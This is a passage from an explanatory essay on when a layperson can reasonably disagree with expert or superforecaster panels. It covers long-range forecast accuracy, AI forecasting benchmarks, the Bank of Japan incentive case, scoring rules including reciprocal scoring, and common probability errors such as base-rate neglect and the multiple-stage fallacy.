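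The comparison with domain experts is less clear. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in an interview that the Good Judgment Project showed ordinary people could be as accurate as experts, or maybe more accurate, in some domains (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). In the XPT, superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

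### From months to decades

Almost all of this evidence covers periods of days to a few years. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that this is because scientists don't want to wait fifty years for their results. He calls one study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot".

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions included whether particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would move. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no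 advantage at short range.

This suggests that a reader can check how well a group has forecast the subject over one or two years. If the group did better than others, some of its advantage may last for decades, at least where change is slow. If it didn't, there is little reason to expect an advantage later. The study can't support much more than that, because it covers only two topics in world politics, and the forecasters could draw on decades of experience with both. It also provides little evidence about superforecasters, who got the name from a project that began in 2011. Nobody can score a 25-year forecast by one of that project's members until 2036 at the earliest.

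Even if skilled forecasters have a real advantage, it should shrink as they predict further ahead. A good forecaster of next month's election can use polls, candidates' health and recent news. None of that exists yet for an election forty years away, so everyone has to rely on how often similar outcomes have occurred in the past. Some systems can't be predicted beyond a certain point, however skilled the forecaster. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nobody knows where the limit is for most social and political questions.

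AI may eventually let researchers test long-range forecasting without waiting years for the outcomes. Alexander describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI, ask it to forecast those events, and compare its answers with history. This would show how well that AI forecasts over long periods, though human forecasters might do better or worse.

### Why rare events give almost no feedback

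Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle a disagreement about extinction, even if someone kept the records. The likelihood ratio shows why. It divides the probability that one forecast gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the other gave to it. Suppose one panel puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and another puts it at 3%. If humanity survives, the first panel gave that outcome 99.62% and the second gave it 97%. The ratio is

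0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03.

If humanity survived the century, a historian who had thought the two panels equally likely to be right would move from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the lower forecast. With the risk spread evenly over the century, each year without extinction favours that forecast by a factor of only about 1.0003, so it would be a mistake to treat a few safe years as a success for the panel that gave it. Extinction would favour the higher forecast by a factor of about 8, but no one would be alive to compare the forecasts.

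For comparison, suppose two people give an ordinary political event probabilities of 30% and 60%. If it happens, the result favours the higher forecast by a factor of 2. If it doesn't, the result favours the lower one by a factor of 1.75. Four independent results like this, all favouring the same forecaster, would give a combined factor of at least 9. Reaching a factor of 10 with questions like the one on extinction would take about 86 independent questions, with none of the events occurring.

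Forecasters can get some practice with small probabilities by answering many questions about unlikely events, such as coups in stable countries. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of a thousand events, about ten should happen, and thirty would suggest that the forecasts were too low. This test requires the events to be reasonably independent. Even then, someone who can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk for coups, which have many historical examples, may not be able to do so for human extinction, which has never happened. Karger says that forecasting researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains, and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low.

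The lack of feedback also stops forecasters from improving. Someone who overstates the chance of rain finds out within a week, but someone who overstates or understates the chance of a once-in-a-thousand-years disaster by a factor of ten will probably never find out. This applies to the dissenter as much as to the panel.

### Superforecasters and AI forecasting systems

Superforecasters may no longer be the most accurate on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half comes from "market questions", which the institute takes from forecasting platforms. These are more often about one-off events.

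In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best one, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, where superforecasters had kept their lead longest. When the institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, it got a p-value of 0.41, so a difference that size could easily be chance. That doesn't prove they are equal, because a small sample can hide a real difference. According to *The copier line* (2026), the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions, compared with 521 dataset questions. The two types have equal weight overall, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset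 question.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, whereas AI developers have kept improving their systems since. The institute has to estimate statistically how those superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but the institute itself says this estimate grows less reliable with time. The institute has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

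Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy prediction markets. In an earlier analysis by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Copying a good market is a sensible way to be accurate, but an AI that does so provides no independent evidence that the market is right.

Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions avoid the problem of the old baseline. Good Judgment cites the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had beaten AI teams by a large margin. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead over the ten best AI systems fell from about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 difference was far from statistically significant, although four of the ten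 professionals still beat every individual AI system.

In September 2026, an AI also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, similarly compares earlier results to exhibition matches. The evidence supports rough parity between AI and human forecasters over weeks and months, but AI systems haven't existed long enough to show whether they can forecast over decades.

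A layperson can now get an AI forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars, while a superforecaster team can take a week and cost more than $10,000. Quick AI forecasts make it much easier for people to check their own estimates of an election or an interest rate. For a question about 2100, an AI forecast is another opinion with no relevant record behind it.

Good forecasters can also do badly in a particular field, and AI progress may be one. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports a survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI reached apparent parity within months, which is still short of beating the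 benchmark.

Alexander gives two explanations for the misses. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which may work badly in a field that is changing fast. Alternatively, the misses may share a single cause. If AI improved faster between 2022 and 2026 than forecasters expected, they would have gotten dozens of related questions wrong together, and the next few years might be different. When counting a panel's failures or successes, it therefore helps to ask how many of them are independent of one another.

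### When a past record should count

Researchers have disagreed about how far to trust experts' judgement. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a sceptical tradition, which includes Tetlock's work, and a more favourable one associated with the psychologist Gary Klein. In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a leading sceptic, agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the subject is regular enough to predict and the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with feedback. These conditions also help to decide whether a forecaster's past record applies to a new question.

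| Feature of the question | The record counts for more | The record counts for less |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | The answer comes about as soon as in the scored questions | The answer comes many years later |
| Base rate | Similar events happen fairly often | Similar events are very rare or have never happened |
| Feedback | The forecasters have seen the results of many similar forecasts | They have seen few results or none |
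| Novelty | Familiar causes will decide the outcome | The outcome depends on something new |

The question of whether a central bank will cut interest rates next month does well on all four features, so a superforecaster's record should count almost in full, and a layperson would need unusual information to justify a different probability. The question of how many countries will have nuclear weapons in 2050 is mixed, because the horizon is long but there are decades of history to learn from and some evidence that specialists have an advantage. The question of whether a new technology will cause human extinction by 2100 does badly on all four. A record on short-range political questions counts for little there, beyond showing that the forecasters are careful and generally well calibrated.

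A panel's weak record justifies giving a dissenter's estimate more weight only if the dissenter can explain why the difficulty of the question increases the panel's error by a larger proportion than their own. In the earlier example, a layperson whose typical error was twice the panel's, and independent of it, did best by giving their own estimate 20% of the weight. If a harder question doubles the panel's error but leaves the layperson's unchanged, the best weight rises to 50%. If it doubles both errors, the best weight is still 20%.

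## Checking whether the forecasters have reason to get it wrong

Forecasters may have reasons not to be accurate even when they could be. An official may gain by sounding confident, and an analyst may lose nothing by being careless. People who make a debunking argument cite motives like these to claim that experts hold a view, or say they do, for reasons unconnected with its truth. One of Alexander's two excuses for disagreeing with experts is a debunking argument, that an official body has bad incentives. Debunking arguments are easy to make because almost everyone has some interest in what they predict. A reader therefore needs a way to tell when an incentive has probably changed a forecast.

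Incentives can distort what forecasters believe or only what they publish. An economist who designed a policy may overlook signs that it is failing and sincerely predict success. A colleague may see those signs and predict success anyway to keep her job. An outsider might learn the colleague's accurate opinion, for example by asking her after she retires. But the designer believes the forecast, so a dissenter has to find someone who studied the same evidence without the same stake in the policy.

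### How institutions get stuck with mistakes

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky explains how a body full of intelligent people can go on acting on a wrong view. He gives three causes:

- The people who decide don't bear the cost of a mistake. For example, a scientist who runs a large study to confirm someone else's result gets little credit for it, so the study may never happen even if patients badly need the answer.
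- The people who know better can't prove it. A buyer may offer only $8,000 for a sound used car worth $10,000, because the owner of a faulty car would also claim that it was sound. Similarly, an official who gets advice from hundreds of people can't easily tell which of them is right.
- Nobody can change course alone. If universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, and those journals expect a certain statistical method, a researcher who switches to a better method by herself may damage her career. Everyone might be better off if they all switched together.

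These problems are much smaller in a liquid market, where many people can buy and sell quickly. Anyone who notices that a share is too cheap can buy it and profit, and the buying pushes the price up until the error is gone. Traders also find out quickly whether they were right. Yudkowsky therefore thinks he has no chance of predicting a 5% move in Microsoft's share price over the next two months. An investor who thinks a central bank has the wrong policy can trade on that belief, but the trade doesn't change the policy, so the mistake can last for years even when most traders know about it.

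Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, points out that many of an institution's experts may know that a critic is right and still be unable to act on it. Yudkowsky's theory therefore explains bad decisions better than bad forecasts. A ministry may continue a programme that most of its economists expect to fail, and those economists might give an accurate forecast to anyone who asked. Someone who rejects a forecast because the institution behind it makes poor decisions still has to show that the incentives behind those decisions also affect the forecast.

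Aaronson also doubts that we need such mechanisms to explain most failures. He estimates that in about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he found a single person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. Bad incentives also don't prove that an institution has made a mistake, as Yudkowsky accepts. He wouldn't have been surprised if the Bank of Japan's governors were competent, or very surprised if they weren't, so he needed other evidence to conclude that they were wrong.

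### The Bank of Japan

The Bank of Japan is Yudkowsky's main example of experts making a mistake that a layperson could recognize. In a footnote to a paper, he called Japan's monetary policy deranged because the bank was creating too little money. A friend who read the draft asked how he could know that. Japan's economy might have been weak because its population was ageing, few women had paid work, or the government regulated markets heavily. Yudkowsky, who is not an economist, had read economists' blogs, especially Scott Sumner's, and trusted them because their arguments seemed sound and their earlier predictions had come true. He believed the policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars in inflation-adjusted economic growth. Only the bank could correct the mistake, and its governors received no bonus when the economy did better.

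Yudkowsky had picked a side in a dispute among experts, which he considers far easier than making an original contribution to a field. Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank of Japan, and Japanese governments had put pressure on it. The Kent Clark Center asked a panel of leading economists whether different monetary policies could have avoided Japan's persistent deflation, and their comments differed. Anil Kashyap wrote that the bank could have stopped it and should be held accountable. Robert Hall wrote that central banks lose control of prices once interest rates reach zero. Darrell Duffie thought that extreme policies could have created inflation but was unsure that this would have helped much.

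In April 2013, less than a month after his friend's question, the bank changed its policy under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and began buying government bonds and other assets on a huge scale with newly created money. Jiji Press' *BOJ Bulldozes Massive Easing despite Little Yield in Late 2015* (2026) reports that the bank aimed for stable inflation of around 2% within about two years. In October 2015, after little progress, the board postponed the goal. *The Bank of Japan and Monetary Policy* records that the bank adopted a short-term interest rate of −0.1% in January 2016 and a target of around 0% for the yield on ten-year government bonds that September.

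Inflation in Japan finally passed 2% in April 2022, for reasons that Kowalewski and Shirai (2023) describe as external to the country. The Bank of Japan returned to ordinary interest-rate policy in March 2024 (Chuo University, 2026, gives a short history). By early 2025, according to the bank, inflation had stayed above 2% for nearly three years.

Yudkowsky thought events had proved him right. He wrote that real GDP grew by 2.3% immediately after the change, whereas it had previously been falling. Matthew Barnett, who agreed with much of the book, later checked the official data and found that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession of 2008–2009. It grew by about 2% in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda arrived. He also found it hard to see much effect on unemployment. He attributed a jump in prices in April 2014 to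 a rise in the consumption tax. The Bank of Japan had argued in 2013 that analysts should separate the temporary effect of tax rises from the effect of its monetary policy.

Barnett didn't claim that the bank had been right to create so little money. In reply, Sumner agreed that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive, because in the long run the quantity of money doesn't affect how much an economy produces. But he thought there was substantial evidence that Kuroda's policy had helped for a time. Share prices had risen as though investors expected more growth, unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006, and the economy had coped better with the 2014 tax rise than with an earlier one. The working-age population was also growing more slowly than before, so steady growth may have been an achievement. Sumner concluded that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might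 be wrong, and Barnett roughly agreed.

Other readers argued that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's view, because he and Sumner had wanted enough new money to raise inflation, and inflation hardly rose. Sumner similarly says in *Japan hasn’t yet run out of ink and paper* that Australia's central bank is much closer than Kuroda's to what monetarists, economists who stress the money supply, have in mind. The obvious answer is that correcting even part of a trillion-dollar mistake should have had a noticeable effect. But if Japan never tried the right policy, its growth after 2013 can't count as a success for Yudkowsky's prediction either.

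The bank's own figures also suggest a smaller effect than he claimed. The bank estimated that its large-scale easing had raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8%, according to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024). Japan's GDP was about $5 trillion in 2013. If the easing raised it by that much every year, the gain was roughly $65–90 billion a year, and it would take more than a decade to reach $1 trillion in total. A bolder or earlier policy might have achieved more, but we have no data on one.

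The bank may well have been too cautious, and a layperson could find good economists who said so. This doesn't establish Yudkowsky's stronger claim that a layperson can confidently identify a huge policy error. He also misread the evidence in his own favour, which is a reason to doubt his ability to judge the dispute. His account of the incentives is also incomplete. The lack of a bonus could explain why a mistake lasted, but not why governors would create too little money rather than too much. Governors also gain prestige from a strong economy, which gives them some reason to get the policy right.

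### When officials forecast their own success

Central banks have a more specific incentive to forecast inflation close to their target. If a bank has promised 2%, predicting 1% would mean admitting that its policy is too tight. It could also make the promise harder to keep, because workers who expect little inflation have less reason to ask for higher wages. In a country where inflation has long been below the target, this incentive should make published forecasts too high.

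The Bank of Japan missed its original date by about seven years. The miss was in the direction we would expect from this incentive, but that doesn't show that the incentive was responsible. A target is partly a promise, and sincere optimism would have led to the same missed date. Jiji Press attributes some of the early shortfall to falling energy prices. ADBI's *Bank of Japan’s unconventional monetary easing brings global recognition* reports that Kuroda, at his last press conference in April 2023, attributed the miss to people in Japan having long taken it as natural that prices and wages don't rise. We would need the board members' private forecasts from the time to tell whether their beliefs were too hopeful or only their announcements were.

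A forecast from people with different incentives can help reveal bias. Some government bonds protect investors against inflation, so comparing their prices with those of ordinary bonds gives an estimate of the inflation traders expect. In Econlib (2017), Sumner praises a dialogue by Yudkowsky as prophetic. In it, an imaginary central banker insists that the bank's experts are right to expect 2% inflation and that the lower market forecast is flawed. Traders lose money if they are wrong and gain nothing by flattering the bank, so a persistent gap between the two forecasts is a good reason to look for bias. But a gap can't show whether the bank's experts believe their own number. Sumner also advocates the economic theory behind the dialogue, and one successful example is weak evidence of how the two kinds of forecast compare over many years.

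An institution's judgements of its own past decisions can also mislead readers who use them to decide how far to trust its next forecast. At his last press conference as governor of the Bank of Japan, Kuroda said that unconventional easing had been effective enough to take Japan out of deflation. In December 2024, under his successor, Kazuo Ueda, the bank published a long review which said that Kuroda's stimulus had changed consumers' psychology less than planned and that its harmful effects might last longer than expected. Kihara (2024) calls this rare criticism in *BOJ bids final farewell to Kuroda's radical policy experiment*. The review also described the large-scale easing as too weak to anchor inflation at 2%, according to *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* (Kihara and Yamazaki, 2024).

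Arab News' *Economists see BOJ’s policy review as insufficient* (2024) reports that economists still thought the bank had failed to analyse the side effects adequately. If they are right, the bank biased the review by its choice of what to examine, and a reader could trust every number in it and still get too favourable an impression of the policy. The change of governor also matters because Ueda had less reason than Kuroda to defend the old policy and may have had some reason to criticise it.

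The evidential value of a statement depends on how likely the speaker would have been to make it if it were true and if it were false. Suppose a company would call its product safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 80% of the time if it wasn't. By Bayes's rule, hearing the company call it safe multiplies the odds that it is safe by

0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19.

If a company would call its product safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is dangerous, its assurance is weak evidence. Someone who thought the product 50% likely to be safe should raise that only to about 54%. If the company instead admits that the product is dangerous, the odds of danger rise by a factor of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and the same person should put the chance of danger at 80%. For the same reason, the Bank of Japan's admission that it failed to anchor inflation deserves more trust than its estimate of how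 much it raised GDP.

A company has an incentive to say its product is safe, which makes its assurance almost worthless, but the assurance still isn't evidence that the product is dangerous. The same applies to forecasts. Someone who shows that a panel would have said 3% whatever the evidence can ignore that forecast and return to the probability they assigned before hearing it, but they need other evidence to justify 30%.

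### Scoring forecasters so that honesty pays

Forecasting tournaments try to give people a reason to say what they think. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

The Brier score does little to discourage dishonest forecasts when probabilities are small. Someone who believes 70% but reports 50% adds 0.2², or 0.04, to their expected penalty. Someone who believes 3% but reports 0.3%, perhaps to avoid sounding alarmist, adds only about 0.0007, which even a mild wish to impress colleagues could outweigh.

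A proper rule can also stop rewarding honest forecasts when a prize depends on rank. Suppose a hundred people all believe that an event has a 10% chance, and the best score on that one question wins a prize, which is split if people tie. If everyone reports 10%, each gets a hundredth of the prize. A person who reports 5% instead wins all of it if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 90% likely. Over hundreds of questions, luck matters less, so gambling like this helps less. The Good Judgment Project awarded the title of superforecaster by rank, but its superforecasters stayed accurate in later years, so few of them can have won the title by gambling.

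The most serious limit is that a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, so no one can pay a forecaster in 2026 for being right about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk for this reason.

Reciprocal scoring means scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts when there is no outcome to score them against. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median, with larger prizes for closer predictions. Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

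Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could converge on any of several answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Anna always does the careful modelling, the others know that somebody does, and everyone expects careful modelling to lead to the same answer, then Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too.

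Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives. People who were scored reciprocally were about as accurate as people who were scored on the actual outcomes with a proper rule. Both groups did better than a control group that felt accountable to neither standard. This suggests that scoring improves forecasts, and that reciprocal scoring can do so without using the outcome. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed.

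The researchers then asked superforecasters to predict each other's forecasts of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. No one can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so the researchers couldn't score the forecasts in the ordinary way. The forecasters converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues believe hold up well in hindsight. Their convergence alone is weak evidence that they were right, since the scoring method rewards agreement.

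Reciprocal scoring can also hide dissent. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If she is right about the other group, a squared penalty would be 0.0081 for reporting 10% and zero for reporting 1%. If most people in both groups privately believe 10% but think everyone else believes 1%, the published median will be 1%. Karger and colleagues respond that nobody has much reason to expect biased answers from forecasters who are known for their accuracy. That is less reassuring on questions where the forecasters' record is weak evidence of their accuracy.

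Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who knows a fact that the other team may have missed still has reason to use it, provided that members of that team share what they find. If each of its 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But two groups that know the same facts can still weigh them wrongly in the same way, and reciprocal scoring then rewards the shared mistake. A panel forecast that depends on this method is therefore weaker evidence against a dissenter who disputes how the whole panel reasons.

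### Running the check

A reader who suspects that incentives have bent a forecast can test the suspicion in four steps.

1. **Name the incentive.** The reader should be able to say who gains, what they gain, and which forecast would bring it about. "They are all biased" isn't specific enough to test. It also helps to ask whether the incentive would change the forecasters' beliefs or only their public statements.
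2. **Predict the direction of the bias.** The reader should do this before looking at the number, because it is easy to invent a motive afterwards for a forecast that seems too high or too low. Past forecasts can then show whether the bias exists and how large it is. If an agency's growth forecasts have been half a point too high on average for twenty years, subtracting half a point is a reasonable correction.
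3. **Look for experts who lack the incentive.** They may be retired, work in another country or have money at stake on being right. If they agree with the panel, the incentive probably doesn't explain its forecast. If they disagree in the predicted direction, the suspicion becomes much stronger. Economists at American universities had no obvious reason to defend the Bank of Japan, and the mixed comments they gave the Kent Clark Center suggest that the economics was hard as well.
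4. **Ask whether the dissenter has an incentive too.** A blogger may attract readers by claiming that the authorities are blind, and anyone who has taken a public position may be reluctant to give it up. One reader of Aaronson's review complained that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's incentives except his own. Aaronson replied that many people see themselves as the only disinterested party, and that the interesting ones are right about it in at least a few cases. That is a good reason to read such people, but they still have to pass the same test as the experts they criticise.

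Yudkowsky warns that a careless person will see broken institutions everywhere, even where they work. He suggests checking what else a cynical explanation predicts. He describes American babies who suffered liver damage because hospitals fed them intravenously with the wrong kind of fat, while a safer formula was illegal to sell across state lines. If the system had survived because parents didn't really care, as a cynic might say, few would have gone to much trouble to get the safer formula. But some drove for hours every month to get it from a hospital in Boston.

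He has made this kind of mistake himself, taking complaints about one part of physics as a reason to distrust another. After reading attacks on string theory, a speculative branch of physics, he suspected that theoretical physicists couldn't reliably predict a new kind of particle. He bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, and lost when they found it.

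## Checking for errors in statistics and reasoning

Forecasters who sincerely want to be accurate can still make mistakes with probability, and this is the other excuse Alexander usually accepts for disagreeing with experts. People can know a subject well without being good at statistics, so someone who knows little about medicine or AI can sometimes find a mistake in an expert's reasoning.

### Doctors and screening tests

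The best-known examples come from medicine. David Eddy's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (1982) describes a patient whose breast lump had a 1% chance of being cancerous before her X-ray came back positive. Such X-rays detected about 79% of cancers but also gave a positive result for about 10% of harmless lumps. In Eddy's informal sample, about 95 out of 100 doctors put her chance of cancer at around 75%, when it was actually about 8%.

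Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists a similar problem (*Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, 2007). About 1% of the women who attend a screening programme have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers, but 9% of women without cancer also test positive. The gynaecologists had to choose the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer: 90%, 81%, 10% or 1%. Only 21% chose the best answer, 10%, slightly fewer than the 25% expected from guessing. Most chose 81% or 90%.

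It's easier to see the answer by counting people. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 test positive. So 98 women test positive and 9 of them have cancer, which is about 9%. Bayes's rule gives the same result:

0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092.

The gynaecologists who chose 90% apparently confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. After a training session on counting people this way, 87% of the group chose the best answer.

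A patient can correct her doctor on this point without having any medical opinions of her own. She takes the 1%, the 90% and the 9% from the doctor and shows that they lead to a different conclusion. The correct answer is 9%, so she can't reject the doctor's conclusion and then pick whatever number she likes.

These studies tested individual doctors. A committee that writes national screening guidelines usually includes statisticians, who would be unlikely to make this mistake. Someone who has read about the gynaecologists still has to find an error in the particular forecast they want to reject.

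### Mistakes to look for in a forecast

Forecasters can neglect base rates as the gynaecologists did. Suppose two rival countries go to war in 2% of years. Troops gather at the border before 90% of the wars, but they also gather there for exercises in 10% of peaceful years. A commentator who sees the troops may say war is 90% likely. By the same calculation as before, the chance is about 16%.

A related mistake is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to get a base rate, because it is convenient. Suppose two countries sign a ceasefire. Four of the five earlier ceasefires between them collapsed within a year, but 60% of ceasefires worldwide lasted more than a year. A forecaster could defend starting from either a 20% or a 60% chance that the new ceasefire will last that long. An outsider can't prove which starting point is better, but can notice when a forecaster mentions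 only the one that suits their conclusion.

People also repeat a conditional forecast without its condition. If engineers say that a bridge has a 20% chance of collapsing in a record flood, a headline that gives its overall chance of collapsing as 20% is wrong, even though the engineers made no mistake. Readers can catch this kind of error by checking the original question before blaming the forecasters.

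Some forecasts are implausible whatever the evidence. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* excludes XPT forecasts that put the risk of extinction at exactly zero, calling them nonsensical. Under Bayes's rule, someone who starts at zero stays there no matter what they observe. Some participants may have rounded down to zero, but the lowest forecast above zero was about 1 in 100 billion by 2100, which would take extraordinary evidence to justify.

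### Multiplying many stages

Forecasters often break an event into stages and multiply the probabilities. This is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have already happened. For two stages, A and B, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

It is a mistake to multiply the probabilities of two events without accounting for how the first event changes the probability of the second. Suppose a project has to pass five stages, and someone considering each stage alone gives it a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives the project about a 3% chance of success. But if passing the first stage shows that the team is competent, the chance of passing each later stage might be 80%, which gives the project about a 20% chance.

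Nate Silver, a professional forecaster who runs statistical models of elections, made a mistake like this in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2%. But a candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than it was at the start. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't prove that 2% was too low.

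Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100% and overlook ways of reaching the outcome without passing every stage. All three habits make the final probability too low.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), an essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, is a detailed example of forecasting by stages. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. For AGI to count as transformative, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also require it to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at roughly the cost of human labour or less. They list ten conditions that would have to be met by 2043.

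| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
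| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The obvious objection is that the steps aren't independent. If researchers have found the algorithms and AI learns quickly, companies have much more reason to build chip factories and robots, and AI could help them design both.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this. They defined each probability as conditional on the earlier steps, so they weren't multiplying independent chances. They also argued that anyone who wants a total above 10% has to defend very high probabilities for the individual steps. With ten steps, those would have to average about 79%.

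This answers the charge that they used the wrong formula, but a person can call a probability conditional without fully imagining the condition. The result is also very sensitive to small changes. Suppose we keep the first step and the five about derailment, but raise the others from 40%, 16%, 60% and 46% to 60%, 40%, 80% and 70%. None of these looks outrageous, but together they raise the total from 0.4% to 3%. A critic who prefers the higher numbers still hasn't found an error in the essay, and has to defend those numbers with evidence about chips, costs and robots.

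Someone who thinks a disaster is likely can make the opposite mistake, because long lists of routes to an outcome tend to make it seem too likely, just as long lists of obstacles tend to make it seem too unlikely. If ten routes to disaster each have a 5% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. If all ten depend on the same unlikely event, it could be as low as 5%.

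### How the wording changes small probabilities

Forecasters can also give very different numbers depending on how someone asks the question. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the same risks. When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then asked people from the same sample again in a different format. They first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1-in-X chance". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI to 1 in 30 million.

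The first of these medians fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. The evidence about extinction hadn't changed between the two surveys, so at least one set of answers, and perhaps both, is a poor guide to the risk. The format and the examples changed together, so we can't tell from the surveys which mattered more. People may treat 1% as the smallest possible answer when they think in percentages. Respondents may also have picked a number near the rarest examples on the list.

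*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how people understand numbers in emergencies, suggests giving the same probability in more than one format. According to the review, counts such as "3 in 10,000" may work better than percentages for probabilities below 1%, because percentages then need decimals. But readers compare "1 in X" figures badly. Some think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

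A rough base rate can show whether an answer is plausible. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of going extinct in any 78-year period is roughly 1 in 13,000. Someone who gives humanity a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 is implying that we are more than a thousand times safer than a typical mammal, even after adding nuclear weapons and every other risk we have created. That might be defensible, since humans live almost everywhere and can plan ahead, but probably few of the people who gave such answers made this comparison.

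The survey doesn't show that the experts' or superforecasters' numbers are just as fragile. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller among XPT participants, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still change the forecasts a lot.

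The dissenter's own estimate is at least as vulnerable to changes in format. A layperson who feels that the risk is "about 5%" should also ask whether they would accept "1 in 20", and whether they think it is more likely than rolling two sixes with a pair of dice (a 1 in 36 chance). If their answer changes with the format, their estimate isn't yet precise enough to compare with a panel's.

### The error in the LEAP report

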